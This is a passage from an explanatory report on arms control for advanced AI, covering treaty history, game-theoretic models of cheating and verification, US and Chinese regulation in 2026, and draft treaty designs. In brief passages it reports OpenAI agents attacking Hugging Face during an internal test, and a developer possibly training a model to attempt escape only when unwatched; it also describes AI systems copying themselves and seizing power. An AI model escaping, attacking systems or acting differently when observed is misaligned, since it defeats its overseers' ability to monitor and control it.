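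Kennedy's pledge fits how a careful player would act in a trust dilemma, because it committed the United States only for as long as others also held back. The stakes were also low, because each side could keep developing weapons underground. A secret test in the atmosphere therefore offered little extra benefit, and an open one contaminated everybody. None of the three original parties has tested in the atmosphere since, but France and China refused to sign. The Nuclear Museum concludes that the treaty reduced fallout and slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive, but did little to limit the superpowers' arms race.

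### Missiles and missile defences

The 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted the arms race, although neither country had restrained itself beforehand. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country 200 interceptors, later reduced to 100, and an interim agreement stopped both from building new silos for long-range missiles. Both had reason to limit missile defences, because each expected the other to respond to them by building more missiles. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued American advantage in the negotiation as well as disarmament and stability.

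Each side used its own satellites and other intelligence to check on the other. Both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide things from it, and they set up a standing commission to discuss compliance.

A proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit the later success to better satellites. A second explanation is that the missiles had changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and nuclear weapons. By the early 1970s its military missiles stood in silos, while its space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. The second explanation matters for AI because better sensors are of limited use if a dangerous project looks just like a harmless one.

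The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The interim agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile. Later treaties closed this loophole, but the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. This left the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*). Inspections had stopped in 2020, Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and China refused to join a successor. Talks on a replacement had still not begun by late September (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents had agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which is far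 short of a limit on weapons (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

### Why some agreements lasted

Coe and Vaynman model an agreement between a state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. In each round a secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the rival detects it with probability τ. Let v be the value the agreement creates by avoiding conflict, g the gain from arming successfully, k the cost of trying, and δ the discount factor. Without inspections, an agreement can last only if

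δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]v ≥ δλg − k.

The left side is the most that a cheat can lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With the invented values δ = 0.9, v = 30, g = 60 and k = 1, a 7% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the programme has a 10% chance of success in each round. The required chance of detection rises to 38% if the chance of success is 30%, and to 93% if it is 50%. Above about 52%, even certain detection comes too late to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman assume that λ is small, because a state can normally react before its rival has armed very much. A sudden breakthrough in AI could violate that assumption.

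Battleships met the condition easily because they took years to build, usually in the open. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore needed no inspections, and they restrained construction until the mid-1930s. Talks on armies and air forces failed in the same period because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers.

Inspections raise τ, but they can also reveal secrets that help the inspecting side in a war. Britain resisted inspections between the wars partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material were. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because Saddam Hussein feared that they would help the United States overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons that he had already given up. Washington could misread a Chinese refusal to open AI laboratories in the same way.

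| Case | Was restraint worthwhile if a rival cheated? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Could they respond in time? | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and aircraft | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| CFCs | For the United States, yes | Yes, from air samples | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | For the United States, yes | No | Only through nuclear deterrence | Not in the Soviet Union |
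| Tests in the atmosphere | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missile defences | No | Yes, by satellite | Yes | For 30 years |
| Battleships | No | Yes, through spies and the press | Yes | Until the mid-1930s |

Whether a country acted first at home explains little about the outcomes in this table. The United States did so on both CFCs and biological weapons, with opposite results, while the missile agreements lasted for years without any such step. Whether rivals could detect cheating explains much more. When cheating offered a military advantage, they kept agreements only if they could detect breaches in time to respond. Narrow scope also helped, because states gave up less if they could still test nuclear weapons underground.

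The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, is more sceptical. It argues that hostile states don't really limit the capabilities they consider critical, and that Washington is slow to act on cheating because it wants to protect the negotiations. The Soviet germ programme supports the first point, but the ABM Treaty counts against it, because both superpowers cared a great deal about missile defence and still agreed to limit it. The second point is harder to answer, and it means that detecting cheating deters nobody unless a government is prepared to respond.

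One advantage of the drug model over the treaties is that a drug company knows what it must prove to get approval. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for when the treaty should end. A ban on AGI that ended when developers met a safety standard would therefore have little precedent among treaties, though plenty in domestic regulation.

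### Is AI too useful and too hard to see?

Critics of arms control for AI object that AI is a general-purpose technology with countless civilian uses, as *AI and Arms Control*, a CNAS report, acknowledges. Companies earn large sums from it, and software that plans deliveries may resemble software that plans attacks. Governments have a poor record of controlling such technologies. They have failed to limit drones and cyber weapons, and the superpowers failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as one, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Reagan administration decided that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections would reveal too much.

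The objection is weakest where it relies on AI's commercial value. CFCs and drugs were also valuable, and regulation still let companies profit from safer products. Tegmark would let them profit from tool AI in the same way. The CNAS report likewise argues that a ban on all military AI is infeasible but that governments could restrict specific uses.

The best reply to the rest is to limit the development of the most powerful systems, which is easier to observe than the use of AI. Daley describes a large training cluster as an industrial installation that has thousands of advanced chips, needs a lot of power and cooling, and depends on a supply chain few companies control. This makes it more like a missile silo than a fermenter. Governments could exempt most civilian AI, much as the test ban exempted underground explosions.

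The same cluster may train a permitted commercial model one month and a military one the next, and an inspector might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles solved a similar problem. They dropped a proposal for inspections "anytime, anywhere" and agreed on a sensor outside one factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Daley wants AI monitoring to similarly show compliance without exposing secrets, but calls it conjecture whether this would work against a state determined to spy.

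Limits on computing power could also become outdated, as the limits on missile launchers did. Better algorithms achieve more with the same chips, and a finished model can gain abilities without further training if it gets more time to reason. Daley also assumes that neither state expects a small lead to become permanent. A leader that expects this may refuse even to announce its training runs in advance, however well inspectors could protect its secrets.

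## Regulation at home in the United States and China

Tegmark expects each government to restrain its own AI developers before the two reach any agreement. This makes sense in a harmony game, where a state gains by regulating alone. It is risky in a trust dilemma, where restraint is the better choice only if the rival also holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, regulating leaves a state worse off whatever its rival does. However, these results assume that a rule restrains developers completely, which most rules do not.

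### When a state gains by regulating alone

A rule may prevent harm at home that has nothing to do with the rival, such as fraud or attacks on local companies. With the racers' payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a state that holds back gives up 1 if its rival also holds back (3 rather than 4) and 2 if its rival races (0 rather than 2). If holding back also prevents domestic harm worth more than 2, the state should hold back regardless of what its rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a harmony game. If that harm is worth between 1 and 2, the game becomes a trust dilemma.

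Some rules also slow development only slightly. If a rule slows it a tenth as much as full restraint would, and the strategic loss shrinks in proportion, the state gives up at most 0.2. Even a modest benefit at home then justifies the rule.

A state might also regulate to signal that it is willing to hold back. In the last of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's tables, two racing states get a payoff of 1 each and would get 5 each by holding back. A state that publicly stops while its rival keeps racing gets 0, so stopping is worth the risk if it has more than a 20% chance of persuading the rival to stop as well. But the rival has reason to be persuaded only by a rule that a state intent on racing would not adopt, so a law that places no burden on the state's own developers is little more convincing than a verbal promise.

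The first two exceptions mostly favour weak rules. A state gives up little by requiring developers to publish safety plans, because they can go on building whatever they like. If it adopted Tegmark's approval test, it would give up its chance of building AGI first until somebody solved the control problem. Disclosure laws may be worth having, but a law meets Tegmark's condition only if officials can use it to stop a system from being built.

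### What Washington is trying to win

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls an American victory imperative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite it as an example of support for racing to AGI. They define a state as racing to AGI if its AI policy aims mainly to get there before anyone else. Such a state prioritizes slowing its competitors and avoiding rules that slow its own developers.

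The administration has followed the first priority fairly consistently. Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome" regulation and rules out requiring companies to get a license before releasing new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, the American broadcaster VOA reported. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

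American policy on the second priority is less consistent. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

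The controls began to tighten again in November, after a scandal over a suspected Chinese spy's ties to Huang. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of both parties tried to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

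A government convinced that the first AGI would decide everything would be unlikely to license the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to its main rival. Officials defended the sales partly on the commercial grounds that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The Action Plan similarly states that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. Washington clearly wants to lead in AI, but its policy fits a long commercial and military competition at least as well as a sprint to AGI.

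Export controls also affect how risky it is for Washington to regulate AI at home. If Roussel and colleagues' model is right, a wider American lead would make a unilateral American rule less risky but would not make Beijing more willing to adopt the same rule.

### American rules that disclose and rules that stop

The binding American rules on advanced AI come from the states, and Tam summarises them for developers in *United States*. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common focus of the three laws. None of these laws creates the approval test that Tegmark wants.

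In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In November 2026, the state recommended that future legislation include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

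At the federal level, the administration has preferred voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary steps, such as internal and external safety audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". External audits could make a company's conduct easier to see, but a company that ignored the auditors would not be breaking the law.

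Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, but none had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte, would require developers of the largest models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding "an imminent catastrophic risk".

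That emergency power could stop a system, but officials would have to recognise the danger first. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, notes that the bill's strongest powers apply only to catastrophic risks, such as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries. The July attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so to use the power then, an official would have had to argue that the attack pointed to something far worse. The post also notes that a developer can reduce the number of escapes it must report by training a model not to try to escape, or by training it, perhaps unintentionally, to try only when nobody is watching.

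Three representatives from both parties outlined a similar bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. It would add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and it would leave states free to go further, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). For three years, the original FRONTIER proposals would have overridden state laws on how developers build models. That provision drew the most opposition, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In November, one of Obernolte's Democratic partners was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

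The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had enough staff and had issued safety rules. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. OpenAI probably used more than that to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the pause would stop routine work at AI companies. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that developers of the most advanced permitted models would need government authorisation, and that some people who recklessly broke the law could face 20 years in prison.

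| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted, with duties starting between 2026 and 2028 | No approval test for new systems |
| White House accord | Signed but voluntary | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Shutdown orders after certain catastrophic incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced and under revision | Emergency orders, including over development |
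| SAFE AI Act | Outline only | Emergency orders against dangerous models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Authorisation before development, and a permanent ban on superintelligence |

Only the last of these measures clearly requires a developer to get permission before it builds a dangerous system. It is stricter than Tegmark's plan in one respect, since he would approve an AGI that passed the test. It also follows his sequence by calling for international agreements to keep other countries from building superintelligence. But the pause would end once the new department was ready, regardless of what China did. In a trust dilemma, a law that took full effect only when China adopted a similar one would be safer, much as the Montreal Protocol took effect only after enough countries had ratified it.

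The less burdensome proposals have found more support, as the payoffs would suggest. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, says that disclosure and outside auditing already appeal to both the large developers and safety advocates. A country might also want a kill-switch requirement whatever its rival did. Representative Ted Lieu's proposal would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. They could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

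The president can veto anything stronger. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. AP quotes an analyst at Georgetown University who thinks Democrats might do well to align their bills with the legislative framework the White House issued in March. In that framework, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI, but none of these goals is about loss of control.

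### China's rules for public services

China has had national rules for AI services since 2022, when its regulation of recommendation algorithms took effect. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023 and rules on generative AI that August. A company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, a major chatbot needs official clearance before public release, a kind of requirement that Trump's executive order excludes.

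These rules have delayed Chinese companies. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, while companies everywhere were rushing to compete with ChatGPT, but could not release it to the general public until the end of August. That suggests Beijing will accept some delay when it cares enough about preventing harm. Its tolerance for delay had limits, though, and regulators softened the rules between the April draft and the final version to make room for innovation.

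China's 2023 rules on generative AI mostly target harmful content. Whatever the United States does, the Communist Party gains from controlling what chatbots say, so China is in a harmony game on content regulation and doesn't need foreign cooperation. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a dangerous system and use it internally without the clearance that a chatbot needs. This gap is serious because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

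Chinese officials and experts discuss loss of control. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, describes a future in which AI systems acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take power from people. A second edition followed a year later, but the framework is guidance rather than law. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, so their position is similar to that of the companies that signed the American accord.

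A general AI law could go further. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025, and groups of scholars published their own versions. Legislators instead amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article that supports AI research and calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. Neither country has built the regulator that Tegmark's sequence starts with. The Chinese government has more power to keep an AI product off the market, but more legislators in the United States are openly proposing to stop superintelligence.

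### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

The case for American racing depends on China racing too, or starting soon. China's 2017 development plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, but a country can lead in AI without trying to be the first to build AGI. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan.

Most of Beijing's recent policy aims to spread existing AI through the economy. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council set targets for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also wants AI used in science, factories, consumer goods, public services and government. These goals suggest that Beijing expects to benefit from something like Tegmark's tool AI.

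China's treatment of foreign chips also suggests that it is not sprinting to AGI. In 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the US government allowed them to buy. A government in a sprint would presumably have taken every useful chip it could get. China's government apparently cared more about building its own chip industry, although that would also help it in a longer race.

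Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as a certainty and only a starting point, with superintelligence as the final goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. DeepSeek's founder has also said that his company is working towards AGI. Executives in China, like those in California, have commercial reasons to make such claims, but spending on that scale suggests that Alibaba's are more than marketing. The government has not stopped these companies. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to "general artificial intelligence", a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose models.

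Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, made the best-known case against the claim that the United States and China are racing to AGI in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found little evidence that China was pursuing global dominance through superintelligence, and he warned that American talk of such a race could help start one. The article in Transformer draws on a later paper he co-wrote, which argues that the claim may rest on basic misconceptions about China's priorities and distorts debate in both countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think no race to AGI was under way when they wrote, despite the rhetoric.

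On the public evidence, Beijing is competing hard across AI and letting its companies pursue AGI, but it isn't organising the country around reaching AGI first. This is a good reason for Washington not to assume that China is sprinting towards AGI, but a weaker reason to regulate alone, because Beijing's intentions could change quickly. The chips, engineers and power plants used to spread AI through the economy could also serve a sprint if Beijing decided that AGI was close, and a military project might not appear in public plans. The evidence therefore supports trying to find out how Beijing would respond to US restraint more than assuming that it would or wouldn't reciprocate.

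### Calls for pacing from inside the industry

Companies helped spread the race story. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. OpenAI has used the AGI race to argue against rules on copyrighted material. The day after Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war".

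By November 2026 Wang was Meta's chief AI officer, and his tone had changed. In his essay "Superintelligence is Arriving", he wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. He thought the main scientific obstacles were probably solved and that AI would soon automate its own research. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that he criticised the "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable and its safety as the only problem. But Wang did not say whether Meta was on the dangerous path. In a follow-up post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he pointed to Meta's delay of a model, the voluntary accord and Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to put most of their computing power into serving customers. A law binding Meta's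 competitors would be more reliable than any of these.

In 2024, Amodei wanted democracies to turn their lead into military superiority. In June 2026, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and export controls were not enough. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination and global cooperation.

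Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, proposes binding rules. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before going further. Officials could block training as well as release, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A law like this could meet Tegmark's condition, depending on how strict the thresholds were.

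Amodei still disagrees with Tegmark about stopping. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He still values the American lead for largely the same reasons, but he would now use part of it to work on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. That is a fair criticism of models that give every racing state a 15% risk, but it doesn't establish that careful developers can make the risk small enough, which Tegmark disputes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to superintelligence itself, even as it tries to set a good example.

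Other critics suspect that Amodei wants rules because they would protect his company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Hot Air claims that the likely auditors have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the start-up Argil, says that companies able to afford large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his further complaint that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who would control the kill switch.

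The charge is strongest where it concerns auditors. A company that helps to fund its own inspectors can expect gentler inspections, so Congress would need to bar such ties or have government staff do the testing. The claim that these rules would shut out start-ups is weaker, because many of them spare small companies. Lieu's bill, for example, would generally cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. Anthropic's current 14-day waiting rule applies only to its models that advance the frontier, and a similar law would slow the leader and let followers catch up. The companies that used China to argue against regulation also had interests at stake, so a proposal can't be judged by whether it benefits its author.

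Whether the United States could adopt Amodei's waiting period and stay ahead depends on the size of its lead over Chinese models, which he says is rarely more than six to 12 months. If the lead is seven months and each wait delays progress by its full length, three 90-day waits or four 60-day waits would use it up. The actual delay should be shorter, since people and older models would keep working during each wait. It would also be spread over several generations of models, during which China's own problems might slow it down. But a lead allows only a limited delay, and Tegmark would wait decades for a safe AGI. To hold its companies back for anything like that long, Washington would need good evidence that Chinese companies were waiting too.

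## Agreement between the two states: verification, enforcement and the 2026 talks

A treaty could require Washington and Beijing to give each other the evidence that each would need before holding its companies back for years. But no court or police force can make either state comply, so a treaty lasts only while each does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theorists call such an agreement self-enforcing.

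### What would make each side keep its word

A self-enforcing agreement on AGI has to meet four conditions:

1. It limits something that outsiders can observe.
2. Each side can discover a breach and respond before a secret sprint to AGI succeeds.
3. The penalty for getting caught outweighs the chance of winning by cheating.
4. No third country can build what the two have given up.

How large the penalty must be depends on how fast inspectors work. Suppose a secret sprint takes L months, inspectors have a chance d of discovering it in any month, and the other side then needs r months to stop it. The cheat wins if nobody discovers the sprint in its first L − r months, which has probability u = (1 − d)^(L − r). Let G be what the cheat gains by winning and F what it loses if it is caught, both compared with keeping the agreement. Cheating doesn't pay if

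F/G ≥ u/(1 − u).

The table assumes that a response takes three months.

| Length of the sprint | Penalty needed if inspectors have a 10% chance each month | Penalty needed if they have a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months or less | No penalty is enough | No penalty is enough |
| 4 months | 9 times the gain | 2.3 times the gain |
| 6 months | 2.7 times the gain | 0.5 times the gain |
| 12 months | 0.6 times the gain | 0.04 times the gain |

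The first row is based on the assumption that a state can ignore any punishment once it has built AGI and gained a decisive advantage. Lengthening the sprint therefore strengthens an agreement more than raising the penalty does, and the surest way to lengthen it is to limit how much computing power a state can hide.

The penalty must also be one the other state would be willing to impose. In a trust dilemma, the obvious penalty is to resume racing, which is the injured state's best response anyway. In a prisoner's dilemma, that may not be enough, and the two states would have to add trade sanctions, the loss of chip supplies or something harsher.

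Third countries are the easiest part of enforcement for now. A few companies make nearly all of the world's most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan and with Dutch machines, so the US and China could refuse chips to any country outside the agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with outsiders. This gets harder as more countries learn to make good chips and as better algorithms let fewer chips do the same work.

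### What inspectors could check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) examines several possible agreements, assuming that states would actively try to deceive each other. It concludes that states could verify many of them without speculative advances in technology. A small number of AI-enabled cameras would be enough to verify some agreements, but verifying others would require years of research and testing or have serious political drawbacks.

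Nearly all verification proposals start from computing power, because large clusters of chips are hard to hide. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts the methods by how much help the inspected state has to give. Satellites and spies require none, inspections require the state's permission, and checks built into chips require hardware rules to be in place before anyone installs the chips.

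| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | Large data centres and their growth | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips compute | In use |
| Power records, customs data and espionage | Unexplained electricity use or chip purchases | Sites with their own power, and smuggled chips | In use, but not under any AI treaty |
| Chip registry and factory inspections | How many chips exist and who owns them | Chips made before the registry began, and secret factories | Proposal |
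| Cameras and inspectors in data centres | Chips that someone moves, adds or rewires | The purpose of a computation | Equipment exists, but no agreement uses it |
| Location checks on chips | Chips that have left their declared site | Chips that stop answering | Early, optional software |
| Training records that inspectors can replay | The size and kind of a training run | Anything on undeclared chips | Research |
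| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret plans | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Domestic schemes only |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. If a chip responds to a signal from a known server within ten milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. This can show that a chip has left a continent, but not that it has moved to a neighbouring building.

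Training records would reveal much more. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would read the snapshots from a sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training to check whether the recorded method produces the same snapshots. If a forbidden run occupies 10,000 of a million declared chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

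A sample drawn from declared chips will not include undeclared ones. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The smugglers were evading American export controls rather than a treaty, but the estimate shows how many chips a government can miss even when it is trying to count them.

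A training run of 10²⁶ operations, on the scale of the largest runs of 2025, would take about 7,900 years on a single Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A state with 10,000 hidden H100s would finish in nine and a half months, and one with 140,000 in three weeks. Newer chips are faster. The whole sprint would take much longer than the final run, because it would also need experiments and many failed attempts. But inspectors can't count on catching a three-week run while it is happening, so they have to find the chips beforehand.

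Larger chip clusters are easier to detect because they use more power. With cooling, 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use, while 140,000 draw nearly 200. A state could therefore hide a slow sprint fairly easily, but a fast one would be much harder to hide unless the state split the chips among many sites.

Inspectors have no comparable way to detect better algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued for four years, a permitted training run would achieve what took about 64 times as much computing power at the start.

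*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of checks, some built into chips, some attached to them and some relying on people. It also warns that many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined attacker. An agreement signed tomorrow would have to rely on satellites, spies, human inspectors and cameras, which are best at finding large buildings.

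False alarms could also end an agreement. If there is a 5% chance that a rival is cheating, and an inspection system flags 90% of cheats but also 10% of honest states, about two in three alarms would be false. An agreement that collapsed at the first alarm would probably collapse over cheating that had not happened, so the two states would need a forum for discussing suspicions and a right to inspect again.

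### Sabotage as a penalty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think their version of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, can work without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state which sees a rival trying to gain sole control of superintelligence has the motive and the means to wreck the project, from covert interference and cyberattacks up to strikes on data centres. If every power expects this, none will try. They believe this standoff, which they named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, already exists. They think governments should keep it stable by making clear which steps would follow which provocations, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see enough to avoid mistakes.

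The proposal meets the third condition with little diplomacy, because neither state has to sign anything, but it does not help meet the second. A government that wants to stop a bid for superintelligence has to act while the project still looks like ordinary AI research, whereas a government that retaliates for a nuclear strike knows that the strike has happened. This is Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies who count chips and data centres may miss an advance in algorithms, a breakthrough may come too fast for them, and aggressive spying may itself start a crisis.

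The risk of escalation makes the threat of attack less believable. Suppose the state that has just received the alarm described above thinks there is a 32% chance that its rival is really sprinting, and values domination by the rival at −100. Its expected loss from waiting is then 32. An attack that ended the project for good would be worth a fair amount of risk. But an attack that only delayed the rival and removed a third of the danger would reduce the expected loss by about 11. A 10% chance of starting a war, also valued at −100, would nearly cancel that gain, and a 20% chance would make the attack a mistake. The rival can do the same sums and may conclude that nobody will attack. The numbers are invented, but the result depends on how long sabotage would delay a project and how likely it is to lead to war, and strategists dispute both.

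The threat also gives each state a reason to bury, scatter and disguise its data centres, which makes an agreement harder to verify. Hendrycks and colleagues want transparency, but a government seldom reveals its facilities to a rival that has threatened to destroy them.

Sabotage looks more useful as the last step in enforcing an agreement than as a substitute for one. A treaty would define exactly what counts as a breach, and inspectors could investigate before anyone acted. A state that knowingly broke the treaty would be less surprised by the response, and other countries would be less likely to side with it.

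### Two designs for a treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has published one of the most complete drafts of such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, with lower limits for further training of existing models. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored facility, but people could keep using today's AI.

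At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's ceiling, so a cluster small enough to avoid registration would be too slow to be much use for cheating. To train GPT-4, OpenAI probably used about 20 times as much computing as the ceiling allows, so the treaty would rule out repeating work that companies did in 2022. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, though, a run at the ceiling would match GPT-4 after about three years. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

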